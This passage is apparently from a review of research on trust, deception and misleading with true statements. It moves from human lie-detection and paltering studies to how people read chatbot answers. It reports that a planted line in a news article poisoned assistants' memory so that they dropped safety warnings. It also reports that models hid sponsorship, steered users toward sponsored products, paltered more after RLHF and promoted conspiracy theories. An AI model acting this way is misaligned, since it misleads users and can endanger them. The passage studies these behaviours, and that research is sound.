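*Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) tested whether people think more about a speaker's honesty when the outcome matters to them. In the study, 186 students watched a ten-minute job interview. Some believed that the applicant wanted to join a student advisory board, whose work could affect them, and others believed that she was applying to be a research assistant. The first group saw the appointment as more important to their lives, but they wrote down only slightly more thoughts about honesty (an average of 0.81 versus 0.72, p = .60).

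Clare also warned some students that the applicant might be deceptive and asked them to try to tell whether she was lying. The warned students averaged 1.17 thoughts about honesty, compared with 0.57 for the others. Students listed about seven relevant thoughts each, so even those looking for lies wrote mostly about other things.

However, when asked directly on a questionnaire whether they had considered the applicant's honesty, the unwarned students averaged 5.26 out of 7. Either they had thought about it without writing it down, or the questions made them believe they had. The questionnaire scores and the thought lists were only weakly related (r = .33), so lists of thoughts may miss some of the checking that listeners do.

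### Is belief really the default?

One objection is that the experiments themselves create the bias towards belief. A participant who has no idea whether someone is lying, but has to choose, may guess "honest" because most people are. The psychologist Chris Street proposes that people use good evidence when they have it, and otherwise guess from what usually happens in that context.

Street and Kingstone (2016) tested this by having people judge statements under mental load. When participants could say they were unsure, they showed no bias towards belief. This counts against Gilbert's view that belief is automatic. It is weaker evidence against Levine's theory, because offering an "unsure" option already prompts participants to consider whether the speaker is lying.

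Levine replies in IAI's *When to believe lies* that people lean towards belief even after a warning that they may hear lies. That doesn't answer the objection about guessing, since those people still had to judge whether the speaker was honest. The lists of thoughts are better evidence because nobody had to make that judgement. However, a listener who doesn't mention honesty may have no opinion about it, which isn't quite the same as believing the speaker.

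The default may also depend on who is speaking. In survey data from 116,914 Americans, Markowitz, Serota and Levine (2024, *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others*) found that most people felt trusted by others, though men, members of minorities and people with less education or income were less likely to. The survey measured how trusted people felt, not how often others believed them, but the findings fit Street's claim that context matters even before a conversation begins.

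Another objection is that people may notice more than they report. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that the 54 percent figure comes from asking people outright whether someone is lying. They argue that because deception is an evolutionary threat, people should have evolved some ability to detect it. Levine thinks evolution and culture led to an easier solution, discouraging lying. Parents, religions and legal systems all forbid it, so it is usually safe for people to trust each other.

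Sperber and Hugo Mercier disagree more fundamentally. They argue that people are always vigilant, with little effort, and notice it only when something seems wrong. Sperber and his co-authors compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without realising it. Mercier adds that people routinely compare what they hear with what they already believe, which makes them harder to fool than their poor scores in lie-detection experiments suggest.

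Clare's results can't rule this out, because people listing their thoughts would leave out checks they don't notice. Levine's own triggers also seem to require some monitoring, since a listener can't react to a contradiction without comparing two statements. The lie-detection results do count against one kind of monitoring, watching a speaker for signs of lying. *Deception detection research* similarly argues that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's theory of when we should believe others relies on popular but mistaken ideas about how liars behave. Checking whether a claim is plausible doesn't depend on those ideas.

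The remaining disagreement is mainly about what happens before a listener becomes suspicious. This disagreement matters less when a speaker misleads with true statements, because such statements can pass a plausibility check no matter how often the listener makes one.

### When a check finds nothing false

Levine's definition of deception includes omissions and true statements that lead to false conclusions, and his theory treats them much like lies. But two of his triggers for suspicion, contradictions and conflicts with known facts, are less useful for detecting these, just as asking a second neighbour about Paul's "some" wouldn't help Maria. The listener may still notice a motive or receive a warning.

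Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, give the example of a shoplifting suspect who describes his whole day accurately but leaves out a visit to the shop. Camera footage of him in the shop would expose the gap, although he may have forgotten the visit. Without the footage, the police have only his true statements to go on.

One study tested whether truthful statements might still reveal that a speaker is leaving something out. In it, 145 people followed a man who met two others at different places. Some then reported everything, while others left out one or both meetings. The researchers analysed only the parts that everyone could describe truthfully. People who were hiding a meeting gave more generic details, such as "eventually we got to the park", no matter how much they left out. But this was an average difference between groups, found through close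 analysis, so a listener can't infer much from hearing one person mention reaching the park.

### Paltering

Negotiation researchers use the term "paltering" for actively making true statements to mislead someone. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying and from passively leaving a mistake uncorrected. In one of the paper's examples, a car has failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

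In a survey of 184 managers on a Harvard negotiation course, 52 percent said that they paltered (misled people with true statements) in some or most of their negotiations. 57 percent said the same about leaving mistakes uncorrected, and 21 percent about lying. The lowest answer on the questionnaire was "few", so the survey doesn't show how many managers never did these things.

Another reason for some caution about the survey is that other researchers have accused one of its authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say that she helped collect data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth did not know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

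Another of the studies also found that people prefer paltering to lying. In it, 550 people tried to sell an imaginary car for a one-dollar bonus. Telling the truth gave them a 30 percent chance of a sale. Half could lie instead, which raised the chance to 80 percent, and the other half could palter, which raised it to 60 percent. Although lying was more likely to earn the bonus, 55 percent of those who could lie did so, compared with 71 percent of those who could palter.

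Rogers and colleagues tested how well paltering works by having 80 students negotiate the sale of some land with buyers who were secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth more for commercial use, and the students asked the buyers whether they planned to use it that way. All the buyers did. Some admitted it, some lied, and others paltered with remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students rated trust and honesty from 1 to 7.

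| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the buyer planned commercial use | Lowest price the seller would accept | Trust before learning the truth | Honesty rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The sellers had good reason to be suspicious, because the buyer obviously wanted a low price and had not answered a direct yes-or-no question. Yet they trusted a buyer who paltered about as much as one who told the truth, and accepted a much lower price from him than from the truthful one. They may have been less careful than people selling their own land, but they did stand to lose part of a cash bonus.

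### What it costs to be found out

Once the sellers learned what the buyer had planned, their willingness to negotiate with him again fell by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale, whether he had paltered or lied. The 155 participants in an online version judged the two kinds of answer about equally unethical (4.3 and 4.6 out of 7).

People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead do. In another study, 98 pairs negotiated online, and the researchers told some buyers to palter. Those buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 on average, but the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues conclude that people who palter fail to foresee how badly others will take it. Paltering doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than the sellers did (6.1 against 4.6). The difference between these two gaps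 was not quite significant (p = .081).

The same study suggested that paltering can prevent a deal. Negotiations failed in 15 percent of pairs when the buyer was told to palter, compared with 2 percent when the buyer was told to be honest (p = .019). But many buyers did not follow their instructions, and a fifth of those told to be honest paltered. When the researchers instead grouped the pairs by what buyers had actually said, the difference was no longer significant (p = .46).

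Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more in the imaginary deals they completed. The advantage disappeared when the researchers also counted failed negotiations, as the two groups' average profits were $10.6 million and $10.5 million.

The damage to a speaker's reputation depends on listeners discovering the truth, which the researchers always revealed in these experiments. Before they revealed it in the land sale, sellers were about as willing to deal again with a buyer who had paltered as with an honest one. A seller who never hears about the buyer's plans has no reason to change her mind and, like the players who weren't sceptical enough about silence, gets no feedback to learn from.

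## How people interpret messages they believe come from a chatbot

Maria knows roughly what a neighbour can see of her windows and what a window salesman stands to gain. She knows much less about a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text using patterns learned from huge amounts of existing text. Few users know what information a chatbot has on a topic, or what its developers have trained it to leave out. Users might therefore draw fewer implicatures from its answers, or they might treat it like a helpful and well-informed person.

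### ChatGPT in a picture game

In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that the messages in a picture game came from ChatGPT. Other participants had read messages from an adult or a four-year-old in the same game.

On a typical trial, a participant saw the message "red" with three objects: a red square, a red circle and a third object that wasn't red. As before, the sender had a message for "circle" but none for "square", so a helpful sender probably meant the square.

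Like the step from "some" to "not all", this inference depends on a message that the sender could have used but didn't. Participants believed that ChatGPT had been told which object to indicate, so its knowledge wasn't in doubt. The game therefore tests whether people expect ChatGPT to choose its messages helpfully.

Participants divided 100 points among the three objects on 8 trials of this kind and 16 control trials. On the 8 trials, they gave the intended object an average of 60.4 points when the message was attributed to ChatGPT. In the first of the earlier experiments, the average was about 71 for an adult sender and 57 for a child, both significantly different from the ChatGPT average.

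Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, compared the same 40 people with the second, larger sample, in which the average for a child was higher (62.2). People still interpreted ChatGPT's messages more literally than an adult's, but the difference between ChatGPT and the child was no longer clear.

After the game, the researchers showed participants the task from the sender's side and asked how ChatGPT would choose a message. Of the 40 participants, 25 described a process of elimination that leads to the clearer message. The researchers then explained this reasoning and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could do it, and the answers averaged 4.05 out of 5. Most participants who gave the top rating had given the intended object few points in the game.

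### Able to help, but not expected to

Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message but not expect it to. They also consider the simpler explanation that some participants hadn't noticed the inference until the questionnaire explained it. Half of them said they had guessed between the two red objects. Participants who had just learned how to solve the puzzle may well have assumed that a computer would find it easy.

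This could explain why the ratings didn't match the game, but it doesn't explain why people gave fewer points with ChatGPT than with an adult. Some people in the adult group also missed the inference, and 16 of the 40 guessed.

Another possibility is that people put less effort into working out what a program means than what another adult means, because they can imagine themselves in the adult's place and ask why that person chose a particular word. Slightly more participants guessed in the ChatGPT group, as this explanation predicts. But even the participants in that group who explained the inference correctly gave the intended object fewer points than their counterparts in the adult group. They seem to have drawn the inference and then doubted that it applied to ChatGPT.

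Doubts about ChatGPT's helpfulness can't explain the whole result, because the average was below the 67 points that would be right even for a sender who picked true messages at random. Many people probably stopped thinking about the other messages altogether, as in the experiment with a program that was supposed to pick at random.

The researchers also recruited the ChatGPT group separately instead of randomly assigning people to different senders, which weakens the comparison. With only 40 people, the group may have contained fewer who were good at this kind of puzzle.

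The participants reported little experience with ChatGPT, averaging 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. They took part in November 2023, when ChatGPT 3.5 accepted only text. Today's assistants are far more capable, and many more people are used to them, so the ten-point gap may not reflect how people interpret chatbots' messages now.

Other studies suggest that people's expectations depend on how capable a machine seems and how researchers present it. Mayn and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Peña and colleagues in which people describing objects took less account of what their partner could see when the partner was a computer than when it was a human. This difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the computer was a collaborator with the same goal.

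Wu and Cai review older experiments in which people reused a computer's words more often if they thought it was a basic system, apparently to make sure it understood them. Recent studies of language models haven't found the same increase. In typed conversations, users adopted a model's words and style about as much as people adopt each other's. Wu and Cai argue that the older effect came from a belief that computers were bad at language, and that people generally don't believe this about current models.

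### Shortened alerts from an AI assistant

People were much more successful at filling in what an AI system left out in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026). The experiment's 114 participants monitored four delivery drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and altitudes. They had to click any number that crossed a danger threshold, while a voice assistant announced some of the problems. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand warned participants about either most of the problems or only a few.

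For 56 participants, the assistant announced each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other 58 had an assistant based on the Rational Speech Act equations. It used the briefing to estimate what the participant already expected. If the participant should be able to tell which drone it meant, it shortened the alert to "battery low" and used the time saved to announce other problems.

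Participants with the second assistant clicked on a correct number after 95.3 percent of the shortened alerts and 97.9 percent of the full ones (p = .025). They needed more time after a shortened alert ended, but these alerts were more than a second shorter, so participants still found the problem about half a second sooner, counting from the start of the alert. They caught 85.8 percent of all problems, compared with 78.5 percent for participants with the first assistant. The shorter wording may not be the only reason, since the assistants also differed in which problems they announced and when.

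The 95.3 percent figure slightly overstates how well the shortened alerts worked, because if two drones had low batteries, a click on either counted as a correct response to "battery low". When an alert fitted two problems, participants found both 70 percent of the time.

Participants could also use the screen. After "Battery low", for example, they could check four of the 24 numbers and find the low one without considering why the assistant didn't name the drone. But the briefing still made a difference. Among the numbers that fitted an alert, the odds that a participant would click on one first were 58 percent higher if she had expected it to become critical, even after the researchers controlled for the displayed value.

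Das and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of the ChatGPT study because they presented the task as teamwork. A character called Mission Control gave the participant and the assistant the same briefing, and the researchers said the assistant was there to help. In the picture game, ChatGPT had only produced some messages. Participants rated the two assistants about equally competent and trustworthy, so they didn't need an especially high opinion of the drone assistant to understand it.

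The tasks also require different kinds of inference. In the picture game, participants have to think about a message that ChatGPT didn't send. To understand "battery low", they only have to complete the message with something they know or can see. The step from "some" to "not all" is more like the inference in the picture game, so people's success in understanding shortened alerts doesn't show that they would infer "not all" from a chatbot's "some". It also doesn't show that they treat an AI assistant like a person, because no group believed that a human was giving the alerts.

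Neither experiment used the word "some". In their 2026 review of how a speaker's identity affects understanding, Wu and Cai still describe AI speakers as an emerging topic and encourage researchers to study them.

### What users think a chatbot knows

The competence assumption is about the speaker's knowledge, which neither task put in doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, or trivia, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

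The researchers compared these estimates with each model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

One way to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to randomly pair right answers with wrong ones and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence. Confidence scores assigned at random would give about 50 percent.

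| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be right, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

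These participants mostly lacked the expertise to check the answers. The researchers had also chosen questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the two multiple-choice models got only about half of them right. Newer models would answer many more of these questions correctly, so the same level of trust would be less excessive. But higher accuracy doesn't by itself help users tell which answers are still wrong.

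A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some responses had no explanation, only the answer and a statement of confidence, usually in about nine words. People trusted answers most when the explanation was long and least when there was none. But they were no better at recognising right answers with long explanations. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, and the data gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

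A long answer may also seem more complete, although the experiment didn't test this. If it does, users would be more likely to assume that a chatbot would have mentioned anything else important, and that assumption lets them infer "not all" from "some".

Explanations also affect how much people rely on advice. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight if it came with an explanation or if they could ask for one, and less weight if the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. Users therefore respond to signs of limited knowledge only when they can see them.

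### "I am not sure" and general warnings

Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each increase in stated confidence, and the evidence for each difference was very strong with all three models.

The researchers had told the models which phrase to use, whatever their actual confidence. People lowered their estimates after "I am not sure" even when the model had good grounds for its answer, and raised them after "I am sure" even when it didn't. A hedge can therefore make a chatbot seem ignorant when it isn't, as it can for a person who pretends not to know.

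To estimate the effect of accurate hedges, the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but usually didn't know a better one.

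An expression of confidence doesn't show that an answer is complete. If a chatbot writes "I am sure that some of these windows leak", the confidence applies to the claim that at least some of them leak. A user may conclude from this that the chatbot has full information about the windows and infer "not all", but the same confidence could be justified if all of them leaked.

Companies often use a general disclaimer instead of hedging individual answers. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a chat in which an AI chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = .11) or how credible they found the information (p = .15). Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly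 less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the information about data sources. That can't fully explain the result, because the researchers still found no meaningful effect among those who passed. The warning may have been too general, since a disclaimer applies equally to everything the chatbot produces, while "I am not sure" gives a reader a reason to doubt one answer more than another. The information about sunscreen was also correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would help people notice a mistake.

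Participants' ratings were much more strongly associated with their existing attitudes towards chatbots than with the disclaimer. In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist as somewhat more trustworthy (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7), but people can still trust a chatbot more than its accuracy justifies.

### Why the competence assumption fits a chatbot badly

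Maria can estimate what Paul knows from the rooms he has been in. Gaps in a chatbot's knowledge are harder to predict, because users can't see what text it learned from or which sources it consulted for an answer. It may have detailed information about one product and almost none about a similar one, yet describe both just as fluently.

The assumption also requires the speaker to believe either "all" or "not all". A model may instead assign the two possibilities similar probabilities, and participants in Steyvers's experiments could barely tell from a model's explanations when its confidence was low. People sometimes hide their doubts too, but a listener can usually ask them what they have seen.

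Wu and Cai's model has a single setting for how knowledgeable a conversation partner is, and they think people's doubts about artificial partners are mainly about knowledge. But the picture game shows that people can have doubts even when knowledge isn't an issue. A single setting also poorly describes a partner whose knowledge varies so much from one question to the next.

A chatbot may have the missing fact and still leave it out of an answer. The company may have trained it to give short answers, or told it not to criticise certain products. Chatbots also usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce "some" on one occasion and "all" on another.

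Suppose the company that made Maria's windows sells three models. She asks a chatbot whether they leak, and it answers that some do. She considers four explanations for the word "some", which she thought equally likely before she asked. As in the earlier examples, each number of leaking models from zero to three is equally likely beforehand, and α is 1. The table shows what she should conclude.

| Explanation | Chance that all three leak, if this explanation is right | Chance of this explanation after "some" | Chance of this explanation once she learns that all three leak |
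|---|---|---|---|
| It has full information and selects words for their usefulness | 11% | 22% | 9% |
| It has information on only two models | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| A company rule prevents it from using "all" | 33% | 29% | 36% |
| It selects at random among the true words | 20% | 24% | 18% |

If she considers all four explanations, she should put the chance that every model leaks at about 26 percent. That compares with 11 percent if she could count on the speaker to be helpful and fully informed, and 33 percent for a listener who went only by the literal meaning of "some". She should still think it more likely than not that at least one model is sound, but much of that confidence comes from what she believed before she asked.

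The word "some" hardly helps her decide between the explanations. She can ask the chatbot what it checked, as she could ask a person, but its reply is a less reliable guide. Steyvers and colleagues note that a model's stated confidence has proved less accurate than its internal probabilities, which ordinary users can't see. According to In-Mind, a chatbot may also sound reflective without automatically keeping track of where its information came from.

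Suppose she later learns from another source that all three models leak. She can then be fairly sure that the chatbot either lacked information or wasn't choosing its words to be useful. Missing information and a company rule are still equally likely explanations. If the chatbot lacked information about one model, its answers about other products may be complete, but if a rule kept it from criticising the whole range, she should expect similar omissions whenever a full answer would embarrass a company the rule protects.

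## Whether users notice when an AI system misleads with true statements

Maria asks a chatbot about a portable generator she might buy for power cuts. It replies, truthfully, that the generator runs for nine hours on a full tank, starts easily in cold weather and costs less than similar models. It doesn't mention that the exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which makes the generator unsafe to run indoors or in an attached garage. Maria's attached garage is the only place she could put it. She concludes that the generator would suit her, because she expects a helpful and well-informed adviser to mention any serious drawback.

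An omission like this need not be intentional. In a test described in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), Google's Gemini answered a question about a generator in 333 words, starting with a warning never to run it indoors or in an attached garage. The researchers then interfered with the notes the chatbot keeps about its user's preferences by having it summarise a news article containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, saved this line every time as the user's own wish for short answers without warnings.

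Later answers left out a critical item in 93 percent of cases with Gemini, 84 percent with DeepSeek and 34 percent with GLM. When the article didn't include the line, the figures were 21, 7 and 11 percent. At least 97 percent of the answers with omissions gave no hint that anything was missing. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 4, but length doesn't fully explain the omissions, since a 23-word Gemini answer about the generator kept a safety warning. The trick didn't work on every model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved a note about short answers in 13 percent of cases but never saved the part about warnings, and Anthropic's Haiku saved nothing.

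### How training and sponsors encourage omissions

Companies often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how RLHF affects paltering (misleading people with true statements). One of their examples is an assistant that describes a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risk.

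In a simulated shop, the assistant had information about the products, while customers could see only the prices. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of the assistant's answers the top rating, but paltering (misleading with true statements) became 57.8 percent more common. The estimated harm it did to customers also nearly doubled, overtaking that of unsupported claims. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9 percent.

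These comparisons tested two small models that are now old and relied on another AI model to label misleading answers. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label misleading language, the labellers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. This makes the percentages less certain and suggests that ordinary users would have trouble recognising such answers, since even people looking for them often disagreed.

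A company can also encourage omissions by telling a model to favour sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to identify situations in which a sponsored assistant might fail its user, for instance by hiding a product's flaw. They then had 23 models act as booking assistants for a website that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour these airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half of the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

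The models rarely lied about facts. But when a user asked for one airline and the model suggested a sponsored alternative, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89 percent of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98 percent. Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in about a quarter of cases.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. It found the same general behaviour, but some of the rates depended heavily on which AI model did the scoring. On the same 1,000 replies, one scorer found hidden sponsorship in 5 percent and another in 34 percent. So there is good evidence that models will conceal a sponsor's role, but not for any exact rate.

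Google began showing advertisements with its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The experiments show what models may do if a company tells them to favour sponsors in the answers themselves, but they don't show that either company does this.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with accurate claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how far a model can mislead people when it has to rely mostly on accurate statements. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again. The table covers the first three of the four studies, which together had 3,996 participants.

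| Study | Participants | Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | 814 | Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | 818 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

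The instruction to be accurate made the model roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory, but nearly half of this drop came from the model changing sides. In 14.8 percent of the Study 3 conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. Belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, people heard a case for the theory built mostly from accurate claims, and their belief still rose by about eight points.

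The model could make a theory more believable by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A few of the model's claims were also false, but these can't easily explain the whole effect, because belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations. A person who learns only the facts in favour of a theory may be reasoning sensibly when they find it more plausible, but they assume the selection of facts is fair.

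The researchers recruited participants separately for each study, which weakens the comparison between the instructions. Participants in Study 3 were about ten years younger on average than those in the first two studies, and the researchers call all of Study 3's results exploratory.

Participants didn't seem to notice a problem. In Study 1, they rated the model that argued for the theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it (p = .44). Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and more so when the model had promoted the theory. The consent form had told them that the information might be inaccurate. But these ratings are for a model that was free to lie, and participants weren't asked whether it had left anything out.

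After the final rating, the researchers told participants that the model might have deceived them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, to below its starting level. This shows that people can recover quickly if someone who has the whole conversation corrects it straight away. But when the claims are true, there is little to rebut. A correction would have to supply the missing context, and its writer would need to know what that was.

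### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

The conspiracy experiments didn't give participants a direct way to say that someone was steering them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that did, with 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Participants chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or one of five AI models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. After participants chose, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero for detection.

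| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

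Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6 percent did when it was told to hide its intent. Those who noticed could usually tell which books the chatbot had promoted. The main difficulty was therefore becoming suspicious at all, as Levine's theory of everyday trust would predict.

The models seldom invented facts. They praised sponsored books, added caveats to their descriptions of the others, or described the others briefly and flatly. The last two were the best predictors of whether a participant chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues call this selective neglect. It works much like an ad hoc implicature, because a reader who assumes the assistant would have mentioned a book's merits will take a flat description to mean the book has few.

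The link is only a correlation, since the models chose their own techniques in each conversation. The models also often embellished the sponsored books, so the study didn't test misleading with true statements alone. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, someone who chose one hadn't necessarily chosen badly. Participants kept their book instead of taking a dollar at about the same rate in every condition. When they learned about the sponsorship, that rate fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Among those who had used the search page, it fell by one point, which could be due to chance.

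### What the assistant has seen

Listeners in the earlier experiments could often protect themselves if they knew something about the speaker, as Laura's listeners knew how many letters she had opened. The equivalent for a chatbot would be knowing which documents it had read, which helps if the chatbot left something out because it didn't have the information.

A misleading answer can be more effective when the user correctly assumes that the chatbot had the relevant information. If Maria knows that the chatbot has read the generator's manual, she has more reason to think it would have known about any serious danger, and so more reason to conclude that there isn't one if its answer mentions none.

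People also find it hard not to read meaning into missing information. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who received AI predictions about several medical conditions, with some predictions withheld. The clinicians had to confirm they understood that the system was making no prediction about those conditions. They still missed more conditions than they did without AI, as if they had taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Clinicians who had used AI before didn't show this effect, so experience may help. However, the researchers can't be certain that everyone had understood the explanation.

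Withholding details can make people trust an AI more. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-written answers containing some doubtful details. One version highlighted the doubtful parts and another highlighted the reliable parts. A third replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", and a fourth made them vague, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more when it removed the doubtful parts or made them vague, and they didn't think the answers were any worse.

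Grice's traveller took "somewhere in the South of France" as a sign of ignorance. Readers of these vague answers could likewise have concluded that the AI didn't know the details, but if they did, it didn't reduce their trust. Their trust may have been reasonable, because the changes removed likely errors. But a company could use the same kind of wording to hide an accurate detail, and readers would see no difference.

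### Its record and its interests

A user can learn from a chatbot's record only if she finds out what it left out. Suppose she is 95 percent sure that it is helpful, and believes that if it isn't, it says "some" whenever its goal is to hide "all". If she catches it saying "some" when the truth was "all", her confidence should fall to about 83 percent. If she never finds out, the omission doesn't lower her confidence. Participants in the conspiracy study trusted AI more after it had misled them.

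Chatbots also change more suddenly than people do. Based on figures from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71 percent of the time, but Maier and colleagues later measured 45 percent for a model of the same name. They suspect that OpenAI had updated it in the meantime. In the generator test, a single news article made Gemini's later answers much less complete. A chatbot's good answers last month are therefore weaker evidence about its answer today than a neighbour's would be.

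In the credit-card experiments, people discounted advice when they knew the speaker would earn a bonus. Knowing the speaker's interests had much less effect in the bookshop, where the warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which wasn't significant (p = .47). The two versions also ran a few weeks apart with separately recruited participants. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't use it to reconsider what the chatbot was saying. The credit-card participants rated a single recommendation with the bonus stated beside it, which made the connection hard to miss.

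Even a user who thinks about commissions may misjudge the bias. Maier and colleagues found that raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed how often GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by almost 80. A user of this model, which is now old, could therefore have inferred very little about its bias from the size of the commission.

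Some users don't realise they are reading AI-written text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. About a fifth were wrong about whether they had seen a summary. Those who hadn't noticed one could hardly have taken the AI system's interests into account.

### Why a little suspicion changes so little

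Suppose Maria asks whether three generators share a fault, and the chatbot says some of them do. She knows chatbots may have sponsors but is 95 percent sure this one is only trying to help. Under the same assumptions as in the window inspector example, her doubt raises the chance that all three have the fault from 0.11 to only 0.13. A vague awareness that chatbots can be biased therefore gives her little protection, even if she applies it perfectly.

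Complete distrust leaves her with only the literal meaning of "some", and so with a one in three chance that all the generators are faulty. She avoids a false belief but still can't decide which to buy. To find out whether all three have the fault, she has to ask directly, as she could with Paul. A refusal to answer would be easier to notice than the original omission.

People may also be less willing to stay undecided once they have been given an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer questions. Those with access to AI advice declined less often, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy.

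Maria would find it even harder to ask the right question about the garage, because she would have to suspect that it matters where she runs a generator. A buyer who already suspects this hardly needs the warning. Omissions are therefore most dangerous for people who know least about the subject, and they are also the people most likely to ask about it.

### When web search is one click away

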